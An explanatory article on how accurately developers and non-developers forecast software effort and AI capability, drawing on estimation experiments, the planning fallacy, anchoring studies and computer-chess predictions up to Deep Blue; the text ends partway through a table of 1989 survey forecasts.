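# How accurately developers and non-developers predict what software and game AI can do

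## What is being predicted, and how accuracy is measured

Developers and non-developers both form expectations about what a computer program will be able to do long before anyone builds it. Developers are the people who build software or AI systems. Depending on the case, they may be working programmers, authors of chess programs or machine-learning researchers. Non-developers are the clients, players, designers and members of the public who judge software without building it. Some of these expectations were written down before anyone knew the outcome, including the year in which a machine would beat the world chess champion, the hours a website would take to build, and the score an AI model would reach on an exam. Comparing them with what happened shows how far off each group was, and in which direction.

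The xkcd comic *Tasks* (24 September 2014) has become the usual illustration of how differently developers and non-developers see a request. A man asks a programmer for an app that checks whether users are in a national park when they take a photo, and she asks for a few hours. He also wants the app to check whether the photo is of a bird, and she asks for a research team and five years.

To check whether the user is in a park, the program compares the phone's coordinates with a map of park boundaries. To check whether a photo shows a bird, the program has only a grid of coloured dots, and nobody knows how to write down a rule for which grids contain a bird. The two requests sound about equally hard to the man because their wording doesn't reveal this difference.

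The Next Web's *National park or bird?* (2014) reported on 25 October that Flickr, a photo-sharing site, had put a working version online within weeks of the comic. To identify parks, it used the location data stored in the photo. To identify birds, Flickr said it used a deep convolutional neural network, a program that processes an image through a series of layers, each using the output of the one before. After training on millions of images, the early layers respond to short lines and corners, and the later ones to things like eyes and beaks. The network outputs a short list of numbers, which is the input to more than 1,000 yes-or-no classifiers, including one for birds. The team had already been working on this for about a year when the comic came out.

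The comic's programmer was largely right that the bird check would take a research team a long time, but she missed that other people had already done much of the research. In a remark preserved on the fan site explain xkcd's page *1425*, the company put the bird half at "less than 5 years", with room for improvement. Willison (2024), a programmer writing on the comic's tenth anniversary, called the bird check "trivially easy" with any of several existing models, though he thought the comic's main idea still held. The dialogue is invented, so it is not evidence about real clients. It does illustrate how an outsider can fail to see which request is the hard one and, separately, how an insider's sense of what is hard can go out of date.

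### Four different questions

Someone who asks whether a computer can recognise a bird may want any of four answers. The first is a feasibility judgement, which is a statement about whether a program can do it at all, made before anyone has tried or succeeded. It can be a yes or no, or a probability. The second is the date when a program will be able to do it. The third is an effort estimate, the number of work-hours that a specified piece of software will take. The fourth is how well a finished system will do on a task nobody has yet given it. Researchers often measure this performance with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

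By late 2014, software could already recognize birds in photos fairly well, though it made mistakes. A team starting from nothing would have needed years to build it, but anyone who had Flickr's network would have needed far less time. Whether software can do a task, when it will first do it, how long a team will need to build it, and how well it will work are separate predictions, and a forecaster can be good at one and very bad at another. For example, knowing how long a login page takes to build gives a programmer no special insight into when computers will master a new game.

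With ordinary software, clients and programmers seldom question whether a product can be built, and mostly argue about how many hours it will take. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor, argues in *Developing AI Products Part 2* that a team may find it hard to tell whether an AI product is practical to build. Even a high test score doesn't resolve this, because early in a project the test examples often come from the same source as the training examples, so the score doesn't show how well the system will handle data from elsewhere. Ng gives the example of a program for processing medical records, which each hospital may code differently.

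### Why human difficulty is a poor guide

Ng also gives a rule of thumb for teams with almost no data: if even people can't do a task involving images, audio or text, building an AI to do it will be very hard. The reverse assumption, that machines will soon do whatever people do without effort, has often been wrong, even when experts made it. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Papert's *The Summer Vision Project* (1966) proposed having the laboratory's summer workers build "a significant part of a visual system". Papert hoped it would be a landmark in pattern recognition.

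The roboticist Hans Moravec described what went wrong with such hopes in *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991). He recalled that in the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to computers whose reasoning programs already performed about as well as college freshmen. The best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Two decades later, Carnegie Mellon University had two desk-sized machines that played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but roboticists could still manage only a complex, unreliable machine for moving the pieces. Moravec concluded that "in an absolute sense, reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting". People now call this Moravec's paradox, and usually state it more bluntly as the claim that what is hard for humans is easy for machines, and the reverse.

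Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become so efficient at it that everyone can do it and nobody is impressed. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and it feels like an achievement because people are not very good at it. He estimated that the average computer of 1991 was roughly a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about level in narrow areas such as chess or proving theorems, and a million times less capable at perception and movement.

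In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has tested the paradox empirically, that it doesn't predict which problems will turn out easy for AI, and that it really describes what AI researchers find worth working on. The last point is plausible, since researchers have little reason to discuss tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hopeless for both. Once those are left out, the remaining tasks will be easy for one and hard for the other, whatever the truth about tasks in general. Narayanan's objection seems right if the paradox is meant as a law, and the bird detector also counts against such a law, because there a perceptual task became easy. Moravec's examples still support the weaker claim that the effort a task takes a person is a poor guide to the effort it will take a programmer.

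### The inside view and the outside view

Other errors have nothing to do with computers in particular. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, distinguished two ways of making a forecast. A person taking the inside view works from the parts and difficulties of the case at hand. A person taking the outside view asks how similar cases turned out. (Their own words were "internal" and "external" approach.)

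Their example is a building that will be finished on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes, the weather stays good, and so on. Each disturbance is unlikely, so a planner who considers them one at a time sees no reason to expect a delay. But if there are ten independent disturbances, each with a 10% chance of happening, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the building will probably be late. A planner who takes the outside view skips this arithmetic and looks at how long such buildings usually take. Kahneman and Tversky used the term "planning fallacy" for the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take, and noted that it persists in scientists and writers who have already missed many schedules.

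If someone has measured progress over several years, a forecaster can also predict by extending the trend, a method known as trend extrapolation. Computer chess suits this method well because players have numerical ratings.

The best-known experiments on the planning fallacy come from Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. They telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing an honours thesis and asked when each would hand it in. The 33 who finished during the study predicted an average of 33.9 days and took an average of 55.5. The students also gave a date assuming that everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished even by then. Students who predicted a later date still tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times.

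Buehler and colleagues had another group say their thoughts aloud while estimating when they would finish a school assignment. About 71% of those thoughts were plans for getting it done, 7% concerned past experience of any kind, and only 3% concerned things that might go wrong.

The researchers then asked observers to predict when students would finish a computer assignment that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. Each observer saw one student's deadline and prediction, along with the student's plans, record on earlier assignments, or both. On average, the students predicted they would finish in 5.5 days and the observers predicted 8.5, while the students actually finished in 6.8. Nearly half the observers mentioned the student's past record when explaining their forecasts, compared with 2.4% of the students.

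The observers took the outside view, but they were no more accurate and erred in the opposite direction. The students remembered usually finishing about a day before a deadline, but this time they finished well ahead of it. An outside view depends on the past cases it draws on, and these were a poor match for the current one.

This applies only partly to developers and non-developers. A programmer estimating her own work is in the students' position, and a client is somewhat like an observer, as when technical and non-technical staff estimate the same web project. A researcher forecasting when anyone will build a champion Go program is in neither position.

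### Measuring the error

For dates and hours, the simplest measure is signed error, the predicted value minus the actual value. A job estimated at 40 hours that takes 60 has a signed error of −20 hours. An event forecast for 2025 that happens in 2016 has a signed error of +9 years. For dates, a negative number means the forecaster expected the event too early. The thesis students' average was −21.6 days, which understates their error because it leaves out four students who had still not finished two semesters later.

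Signed errors can cancel out. If one person is ten days early and another ten days late, their average signed error is zero, though neither was close. So it helps to look also at absolute error, the size of each miss regardless of direction. Buehler and colleagues tried to correct the planning fallacy by having some students work out when they would finish the computer assignment if they kept to their usual habits, and describe how that might happen. These students' average signed error was −0.1 days, compared with −1.3 for students left alone, but their average absolute error was about the same, at 1.9 days compared with 1.8. The exercise removed nearly all of the group's optimistic bias without making individual forecasts more accurate.

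Forecasts given as probabilities need a different check, called calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Students in another of the 1994 experiments were overconfident. On average, they were 74% certain that they would finish an academic project by the time they had named, but only 37% of them did.

Calibration alone doesn't show whether a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Someone who knows that half of all events of a given kind happen can say 50% every time and be perfectly calibrated. The Brier score reflects both calibration and this ability. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. For example, if one forecaster gives an event a 10% chance, another gives it 50%, and the event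 happens, their scores are (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and (0.50 − 1)² = 0.25. If the event doesn't happen, their scores are 0.01 and 0.25.

A single event is therefore weak evidence of who forecasts better, since things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. Over ten such events, of which one happens, the bolder forecaster averages 0.09 and the cautious one 0.25. If five of the ten happen, the bolder one averages 0.41 and does worse than the cautious one. Forecasters also can't improve their expected score by reporting a probability other than the one they believe. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster controls only the second term, which is smallest when p equals q.

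### Two traps in the record

Old predictions mostly survive because people enjoyed repeating them. Buehler and colleagues open with the Sydney Opera House, which planners in 1957 expected to finish in early 1963 for $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. This example doesn't show how often building plans fail, because people don't retell the ones that went to schedule. Retelling can also exaggerate the error. In the xkcd comic's hover text, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky assigns "a couple of undergrads" to get a computer to identify objects in a scene over a summer, and expects them to solve the problem. Papert's memo planned for a team of summer workers to build a significant part of a visual system, which was optimistic but less so than the retelling. Collecting forecasts before the outcome and counting all of them, as the thesis study did, avoids both problems.

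The wording of a question can also change the prediction. In that same study, the average answer rose from 27.4 days to 48.6 when the question changed from the best case to the worst. Kahneman and Tversky suspected that subtler changes matter too. They suggested that an expert who is asked what a new product will cost to develop adds up the costs of its components, but is more likely to think of other projects that overran if asked by what percentage it will exceed its budget. They offered this as advice and had not tested it systematically.

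Whether a forecast came true also depends on its wording. "A computer will recognise birds by the end of 2014" is correct if Flickr's detector counts, but not if the forecaster meant recognising them without mistakes. Moravec's chess machines present the same problem, since a computer in 1991 could play like a grandmaster only if "play" did not include physically picking up the pieces.

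## Technical and non-technical staff estimate the same web project

In 2001, a Norwegian web-development company with about 70 employees was bidding for about 500 projects a year. The person responsible for a project usually estimated its work-hours by judgement, because the company had no checklists or database of past projects. The company reviewed 275 projects from that year and found that it had underestimated 57% of them and overestimated only 7%. Its staff had worked 111,430 hours, but it could bill customers for only 94,748, about 15% fewer.

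The other 36% of projects were on target, but not always because the estimate was accurate. When customers paid by the hour and the estimate was too high, the team typically spent the leftover hours improving the product. Some teams may also have met a low estimate by simplifying what they delivered.

Kjetil Moløkken-Østvold and Magne Jørgensen, of the Simula Research Laboratory in Norway, noticed that the company lost less on projects with a lot of design work. In seven such projects, only 6% of the hours went unpaid. Designers often estimated the design work and programmers the programming, so the designers may have been better at estimating. But programming may also run into more unforeseen problems, and a team that falls behind can cut design work more easily than code. To separate these possibilities, the researchers had both kinds of staff estimate the same project, and published the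 results in 2005.

### Twenty estimates of one project

The researchers picked 20 employees at random, five from each of the company's four main roles. The developers in this case were the programmers and project managers, who all had a technical education. The non-developers had degrees in subjects such as design and business. They were the designers and the engagement managers, who dealt with customers and negotiated contracts.

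Each person had just under an hour to read the customer's two-page specification and estimate the most likely number of work-hours. The customer published a technical encyclopaedia on paper and CD-ROM, and wanted to sell it over the internet to its 20,000 subscribers and to new buyers. The specification required search, downloads, several kinds of subscription, card payments, a discussion forum, and connections to the customer's existing subscription and support systems. The company was just starting the real project, which none of the participants knew about, and finished it about six months later, after 2,365 work-hours.

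| Group | Mean estimate (hours) | Median estimate (hours) | Median as share of actual effort | Estimates under 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement managers | 1,487 | 1,550 | 66% | 1 of 5 |
| Designers | 1,204 | 1,260 | 53% | 1 of 5 |
| **All non-technical staff** | 1,345 | 1,380 | 58% | 2 of 10 |
| Project managers | 996 | 960 | 41% | 4 of 5 |
| Programmers | 665 | 660 | 28% | 5 of 5 |
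| **All technical staff** | 830 | 907 | 38% | 9 of 10 |

All 20 estimates were too low. The highest, 2,286 hours, came from an engagement manager and was 79 hours short. The lowest, 220 hours, came from a programmer and was less than a tenth of the actual effort. The median signed error was −985 hours for the non-technical staff and −1,458 hours for the technical staff. The technical staff did worse even though programming took up 56% of the hours on this project, compared with 35% on the company's average project.

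The two groups' means differed by 515 hours, an effect size of 1.1 standard deviations. If role made no difference, a gap at least this large in this direction would appear about 2% of the time (p = 0.02). The researchers had predicted the direction from the company's records and used a one-sided test. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value.

The non-technical staff estimated the project more accurately than their technical colleagues, but no more accurately than the company usually did. The company had planned 1,240 hours for it, close to the non-technical staff's average estimate.

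It is less certain that the non-technical staff were more accurate, because that depends on how long one team took. Different teams can spend very different amounts of time on the same specification. Jørgensen, Bergersen and Liestøl, in *Relations between effort estimates, skill indicators, and measured programming skill*, cite a case in which six companies built the same web system and spent from 29 to 527 hours on it. If a faster team had built the encyclopaedia site in 900 hours, the technical staff would have been almost exactly right. The company's record of underestimating makes that unlikely, but a single project isn't enough to rule it out.

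The non-technical staff had worked in the IT industry for about five years on average, and they regularly worked on the same projects as the programmers. So their estimates don't show what a customer who had never seen a website built would have guessed.

### Why the technical staff were lower

Eight of the ten technical staff estimated bottom-up, dividing the project into parts, estimating each one and adding up the hours. Only two of the non-technical staff did this, while six estimated top-down, starting from the project as a whole, for example by recalling how much work similar projects had needed. This is a form of the outside view.

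Overlooked tasks push bottom-up estimates down, because each one counts as zero hours and nothing in the method makes up for it. Someone who recalls the total for an earlier website includes those tasks even without thinking of them. Four technical participants and one non-technical participant wrote afterwards that missing activities were one reason their estimates were lower than other people's. The company's chief project manager also thought forgotten activities were the main source of optimism.

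The estimates only weakly support this explanation. The median was 937 hours for the ten people who clearly worked bottom-up and 1,260 for the seven who clearly worked top-down. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.44), though a test on so few people could also miss a real effect. The gap between methods was smaller than the gap between roles, so method probably doesn't explain all of the gap between roles. Nearly everyone who worked bottom-up was also technical, which makes it hard to separate the effects of method and role. The researchers also had to infer the methods from people's notes and a video of a later discussion.

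Switching to top-down estimation would not always help programmers. In *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, a separate study of seven estimation teams, Jørgensen found that top-down estimates were accurate only if the estimators could recall very similar projects.

Moløkken-Østvold and Jørgensen also suspected that programmers gave low estimates to look competent. The company judged programmers partly on how fast they delivered, which gave them a reason to promise speed. It judged designers more on quality and usability, so they had a reason to ask for plenty of time. Staff rarely learned how accurate their estimates had been, so a programmer who promised too much faced few consequences later.

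This account doesn't easily explain the engagement managers' estimates. In the recorded discussions, almost all of them were concerned about how much the customer would pay, which should have pulled their estimates down, but they gave the highest estimates of any role. The researchers pointed out that these managers also had to make projects profitable, which is a reason to estimate high. But if a manager's incentives can explain either a high estimate or a low one, comparing estimates can't test the explanation, and nobody measured the participants' motives directly.

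Some other evidence suggests that social motives affect estimates. Jørgensen and his colleague Stein Grimstad tested whether irrelevant information biases estimates for purely cognitive reasons or because people want to please. Their experiment, reviewed on the research site It Will Never Work in Theory (2012), involved hundreds of paid developers from several countries. They proposed that developers who see themselves as more dependent on others look harder for hints in a request, find it harder to ignore irrelevant details, and care more about giving a socially desirable answer. This makes the signalling explanation more plausible, though it doesn't show that the Norwegian programmers were trying to impress anyone.

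Length of experience can't explain the gap. The technical staff had worked in the industry for an average of 7.5 years, compared with 5.1 for the non-technical staff, and had slightly more practice at estimating. When the researchers split all 20 participants into a more and a less experienced half, they found no significant difference between the halves' estimates, though the less experienced half tended to give higher and more realistic ones.

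Training doesn't explain it either, since about half of each group had received some. Both groups rated their own estimating skill 2.6 out of 5 on average. But seven of the non-technical staff said they usually underestimated, compared with four of the technical staff. Two of the technical staff believed they usually overestimated, although the company had overestimated only 7% of its projects.

### What an hour of discussion changed

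After estimating alone, the participants formed five groups of four, with one person from each role, and spent about an hour agreeing on an estimate. The group estimates averaged 1,548 hours, compared with 1,088 for the individual estimates, and four of the five groups gave an estimate higher than their members' average.

The members of one group individually estimated 547, 620, 660 and 914 hours, then agreed on 1,339. A compromise would have fallen between 547 and 914, so the group must have found more work in the specification. Five participants wrote that their estimates were lower than their group's mainly because they had forgotten activities, and some groups listed necessary tasks that no member had thought of alone. This supports the forgotten-activities explanation better than the comparison of methods does.

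Discussion made the groups less optimistic, although textbooks often warn that it makes an optimistic group more so. The researchers thought the mix of roles had helped, because designers and programmers overlook different things, and they suggested that a group with similar backgrounds might improve less. Most people also changed their personal estimates, which averaged 1,424 hours after the discussion. The programmer who had estimated 220 hours kept that figure, despite being in a group that had agreed on 1,550.

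The groups were still about a third short of the actual effort. Nobody spent a second hour alone on the project, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from discussion and how much from taking another look. Checklists and records of similar projects can also catch forgotten tasks, and Jørgensen (2014) recommends both in *What We Do and Don’t Know about Software Development Effort Estimation*.

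### How large overruns usually are

The encyclopaedia project took 91% more hours than the company had planned, a much larger overrun than usual. Surveys of the software industry have found that 60 to 80% of projects exceed their planned effort or schedule, and that the average overrun is about 30 to 40%. Jørgensen's 2014 summary put the average at around 30%, with little change since the 1980s. The encyclopaedia project took 71% more hours than the median non-technical estimate and 161% more than the median technical estimate.

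In 1994 the Standish Group, a consultancy, reported a much larger average cost overrun of 189%, which government reports on software later used. Jørgensen and Moløkken argued in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?* that there were good reasons to doubt this figure. The consultancy's later reports gave far lower figures. Jørgensen thinks the early sample probably contained too many troubled projects and the later ones were more representative. He considers this more likely than the industry having become much better at estimating.

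Even an accurate overrun figure doesn't measure how optimistic developers are, because clients choose which estimates become projects. Suppose a job will take 1,000 hours, and five companies estimate 700, 850, 1,000, 1,150 and 1,300. Their average is exactly right. If the client hires the company with the lowest estimate, the project overruns by 43%, and the other four estimates never appear in any survey. Economists call this the winner's curse. It fits Jørgensen's observation that underestimation is most common in competitive bidding, and that in-house developers don't tend to underestimate and may estimate too high.

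The 2005 experiment largely avoids this problem, because the researchers counted all 20 estimates and no client chose among them. But they used a project the company was already starting, and a contractor is more likely to win a job that it has priced too low. This may partly explain why everyone underestimated the project, but it can't explain why the technical staff underestimated it by more.

### Whether low estimates come from skilled developers

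Jørgensen, Bergersen and Liestøl tested whether the lowest estimates come from developers who know how to do the job quickly, as clients who favour those estimates may assume. They studied 104 professional Java programmers at two companies, one in Poland and one in Ukraine. Each programmer estimated four larger projects, which would take days or weeks, and five small tasks. The programmers then completed the small tasks, which gave the researchers a measure of their programming skill.

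On the larger projects, the least skilled quarter of programmers gave the lowest estimates, averaging 43 hours. The most skilled quarter averaged 66 hours, and the two quarters in between averaged 95 and 107. A client who picked at random from the lowest quarter of estimates would have had a 32 to 55% chance of getting one of the least skilled programmers, depending on the project, and a 17 to 32% chance of getting one of the most skilled.

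A low estimate is still not a reliable sign of a bad programmer. The best programmers also estimated fairly low, so the correlation between estimate and skill was close to zero on each of the four projects. Nobody in the study built these projects, so the researchers could judge optimism only by comparing the estimates with other developers' figures. The median estimate for one project was 62 hours, while other companies had taken a median of 215. The median estimate for another was 158 hours, while other companies had taken 99.

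On the small tasks the pattern reversed. Everyone tended to overestimate, and the least skilled overestimated most, averaging 278 minutes per task compared with 112 for the most skilled. The least skilled quarter expected adding a function to a coffee machine program to take 293 minutes, and those who solved it needed about 16. The most skilled quarter expected 98 minutes and needed about 10. The task came with 310 lines of code and looked harder than it was, which the weaker programmers were less able to see. The researchers concluded that low skill mainly makes estimates more uncertain, so they can be far off in either direction.

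This makes the 2005 result more puzzling. The non-technical staff presumably had the least programming skill in that experiment, yet they gave the highest estimates for a large project. One possible reason is that a weak programmer adds up only the tasks they can see, while a designer who compares the project with an earlier one doesn't need to list the tasks. Neither study tested this, and the later one included only programmers.

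Jørgensen, Bergersen and Liestøl also found that the usual signs of skill were weak. In pairs of programmers, the one with more years of experience was the more skilled 60% of the time, and the one with the higher company grade (junior, intermediate or senior) 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They recommend testing programmers on real tasks instead. Two of the three have a financial interest in the company that owns the skill test they used, although their results on estimates don't depend on anyone buying it.

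A developer's earlier estimates may predict their optimism better than their programming skill does. In *Characteristics of Software Engineers with Optimistic Predictions*, Jørgensen, Faugli and Gruschke had 20 software professionals estimate and complete five programming tasks. When two developers were compared, the one who had been more optimistic on the first three tasks was also more optimistic on the last two 68% of the time. Programming skill identified the more optimistic of the two only 56% of the time. The developers were also overconfident. Most thought a task had at least a 60% chance of taking within 10% of their estimated time, but this happened only 15% of the time. The more confident developers also tended to be more optimistic, so a client who chooses a developer for their confidence may get the worse estimate.

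### What the client expects

So far the two groups have made their predictions separately, but in practice a client often mentions a number before the developer has estimated anything. Psychologists call such a number an anchor because people's own estimates tend to stay close to it.

*The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimation* (Jørgensen, 2008) describes a test in which software professionals at a seminar estimated the hours needed for the same system. One group read that the customer thought 50 hours was reasonable, and another read the same about 1,000 hours. Both groups also read that the customer knew very little about the work involved and that they should ignore the number. The average estimate was 99 hours in the first group and 555 in the second, compared with 456 among people who had seen no number. Most participants said the number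 hadn't influenced them at all.

Just asking about a number can have the same effect. Science Norway's *This makes us miss the mark in completion time* describes experiments by the psychologist Erik Løhre with 381 professional developers. One group first considered whether a searchable library system would take less than ten hours, then estimated 30 hours. Developers given no number estimated about 60. A high number raised estimates. Developers first asked whether a map application would take less than 1,000 hours estimated 160, compared with 40 in the group given no number.

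In *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik found that software professionals also gave much lower estimates for the same work when asked how much they could complete in a given number of hours than when asked the usual question of how many hours the work would take. A client with a fixed budget may well prefer to ask how much can be completed.

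These participants had little time and no contract at stake. To test more normal conditions, Jørgensen and Grimstad paid 46 outsourcing companies, mostly in Eastern Europe and Asia, to estimate five projects. The companies thought this was ordinary paid work, and most planned to spend 40 to 200 hours on it. For one project, half of them read that the client's preliminary budget, which was not based on any knowledge of the real cost, was $10,000, enough for roughly 100 hours. Their median estimate was 724 hours, 24% lower than the other companies' median of 956, whereas the 50-hour anchor at the seminar had cut the average by 78%.

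Even the smaller effect is uncertain. Jørgensen called it large and significant in his 2008 presentation, but *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates* (Jørgensen and Grimstad, 2011) reported a large, statistically significant effect for only one of the changes to the specifications, a line saying that the client expected the system within three weeks. Companies that read this line gave a median estimate of 142 hours, compared with 214 from those that didn't. A tight deadline should, if anything, increase the work, since more people have to coordinate in less time. The encyclopaedia publisher's specification mentioned neither a budget nor a deadline, so neither explains the low estimates in 2005.

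Warning developers about anchors helps somewhat. In *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers*, Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen (2018) gave some participants a workshop on biases in judgement. The anchors had an effect size of 1.19 without the workshop and 0.72 with it. Most of the improvement was in resisting high anchors, but a client who wants a low price is more likely to mention a low number. Jørgensen advises having someone else remove the client's numbers from the specification before the developers see it.

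## Computer chess: forecasts from 1957 to 1997

The staff who estimated the encyclopaedia site knew that their company could build it, but in 1957 nobody knew how to build a program that could beat the world chess champion. Forecasters had to judge whether it was possible, and if so, when it would happen. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match that ended on 11 May 1997, with two wins, one loss and three draws. According to the Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997), Kasparov had never lost a match before.

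The developers here are AI researchers and people who wrote chess programs or built chess machines. The non-developers are chess players, columnists and other outsiders. A few people were both, which makes the two groups harder to compare than those at the web company. The signed error is the forecast year minus 1997, so a forecast of 1994 has an error of −3.

### Two ten-year predictions

On 14 November 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon told a meeting of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. He had written the talk with his colleague Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Their forecast was 30 years too early, a signed error of −30 years. *A Prediction Ahead of its Time* reports that Simon later said he had been off by a factor of four.

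Simon and Newell admitted that computers had so far worked mainly on well-structured problems, but they expected the range to widen rapidly (Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). They had almost no progress in chess on which to base a forecast. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) reports that programmers couldn't even get a computer to follow the rules of chess until 1958. In 1967, at the end of the ten years, the outstanding program was MacHack VI, which played like a member of a local chess club.

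A strict judge could say the prediction still hasn't come true, since Kasparov's official title was not at stake in 1997, as *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* points out. But most later forecasters were predicting when a program would beat the champion, which Deep Blue did.

The other famous ten-year prediction had an easier target, beating the Scottish chess champion David Levy. In August 1968, Levy beat John McCarthy, a leading AI researcher at Stanford, in a friendly game at a conference party in Edinburgh. McCarthy replied that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy recalls in *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) that he offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong. McCarthy took half the bet and their host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, took the other half. Seymour Papert, who had planned MIT's summer vision project two years earlier, later joined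 McCarthy's side, and according to the Chessprogramming wiki, the stakes more than doubled.

Levy saw no point in a formal match before 1977 because no program was good enough, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. In August 1978 he played Chess 4.7, a program from Northwestern University, in Toronto. He won 3½–1½, losing one game, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. In December 1989 the machine Deep Thought beat him 4–0. McCarthy's forecast was therefore about 11 years too early, or less if an earlier program could have won such a match.

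Levy won the bet, but by 1979 he was sure that a computer would one day be world chess champion, according to the interview in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*. He had once considered the idea science fiction.

Muehlhauser (2016) traced many old AI predictions to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project. He agreed that AI hype was at its height from 1956 to 1973, but concluded that the hype implied by some of the best-known predictions is "commonly exaggerated". People often cite Simon's forecasts as typical of how early AI researchers exaggerated. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in several kinds of work, including jobs that involve dealing with others face to face. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin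 Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it.

Muehlhauser's finding is about forecasts of human-level AI, so it doesn't change the fact that the chess prediction had a clear deadline and missed it. But it does suggest that Simon and Newell's views were not typical of their colleagues. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, only 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50.

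### Extending the rating trend

By the 1980s forecasters had something Simon and Newell had lacked, which was a long series of measurements. Chess players have Elo ratings, numbers that go up when they score better than expected and down when they score worse. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, explains that the difference between two ratings predicts the share of points each player will win, counting a draw as half a point. If one player's rating is x points higher, that player's expected share is

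1 / (1 + 10^(−x/400)).

A 200-point rating advantage gives an expected score of about 76%, and a 400-point advantage gives about 91%. Programs played in human tournaments, so they were rated on the same scale as people.

In 1986 Levy extended the trend in chess programs' ratings from 1967 to 1985 and found that it would reach the world champion's level in 1994, three years before Deep Blue's win. He published an article titled *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov* (Levy 1986).

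Two ratings from the same period allow a rough version of the calculation. MacHack, which was playing in 1967, had an official American rating of 1523, according to the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer's history on ChessBase. Belle, a machine from Bell Laboratories, passed 2200 in 1983, a gain of about 42 points a year. Hsu and colleagues' figures imply that Kasparov's record rating was about 2900 on the American scale, which computers would have reached in 1999 or 2000 at that rate. They would have reached 2800 in 1997, so an error of 100 points in the champion's rating moves the date by only two or three years.

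The line was fairly straight because of how chess programs work. A program examines each move it could make, each reply, each answer to that reply, and so on. A single move by one side is called a ply. At the end of each sequence, the program scores the position with an evaluation function, a formula that counts the pieces and adds or subtracts points for features such as king safety. It then works backwards from these scores, assuming each side chooses its best move.

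Looking one ply further multiplies the number of positions by about 38, the number of moves available in a typical position. Alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that cannot change the result, reduces this factor to about six. In the 1970s programmers found that each extra ply added about 200 rating points. Making a computer six times as fast therefore added about 200 points, whatever its original speed, and doubling its speed added about 77 (200 × log 2 / log 6). If speed doubled every two years, programs would gain about 39 points a year, close to the 42 they actually gained between MacHack and Belle. Better programming also contributed, so the close match is partly luck.

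The method depended on the rating scale and steady growth in computing speed. It also helped that the top human rating hardly rose. Bobby Fischer's highest rating was 2785 and Kasparov's was 2851, and programs improved by that difference in less than two years. Programmers met at a tournament every year from 1970 to 1994, so there were plenty of results to measure and good ideas spread quickly. Levy didn't have to know which ideas would work, as long as programmers kept finding them and computers kept getting faster.

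The trend didn't always hold. In experiments with Belle, its builders found that an extra ply added less playing strength once the program already searched more than seven plies ahead. On a chart that Hans Moravec published in 1998, the ratings follow a nearly straight line until the mid-1990s, but Deep Blue falls well below it. Levy's extrapolation gave a slightly early date, as one would expect if progress was slowing.

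### The 1989 survey

In January 1988 a reporter in Paris asked Kasparov whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, and he said "No way." Ten months later Deep Thought, built by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen at a tournament in California. Kasparov's forecast was at least 12 years too late, though the question was easier than predicting when a program would beat the world champion.

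The win encouraged some developers. Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion who built the rival machine HiTech at the same university, predicted that Deep Thought's successor would be stronger than Kasparov within three years. Rocks reported this prediction in a February 1989 New Zealand newspaper column, *'Deep Thought' in chess*, and doubted it. He wrote that chess programmers' past predictions had been "wildly optimistic", but that every chess writer who had said "never" had been wrong. Berliner's prediction was five years too early.

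In June 1989, McCarthy made another forecast in *Making Computer Chess More Scientific* (McCarthy, 1989). He thought it plausible that known techniques and expected advances in hardware would produce a program that could beat the world champion in a normal match within ten years. This time he was right, and it happened two years before his deadline.

At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton, Canada, Levy and Monty Newborn, a computer scientist who organised many computer chess tournaments, asked 43 computer science experts and strong players when a program would be able to beat the human world champion. They published the answers in their 1991 book *How Computers Play Chess*. The figures below come from *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), a discussion on the newsgroup rec.games.chess in which Jay Whitley, a reader of the book, summarised the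 answers. Whitley judged the median by eye. The table also includes Levy's extrapolation, which was not part of the survey.

| Forecast | Predicted year | Signed error (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Levy's extrapolation, made in 1986 | 1994 | −3 |
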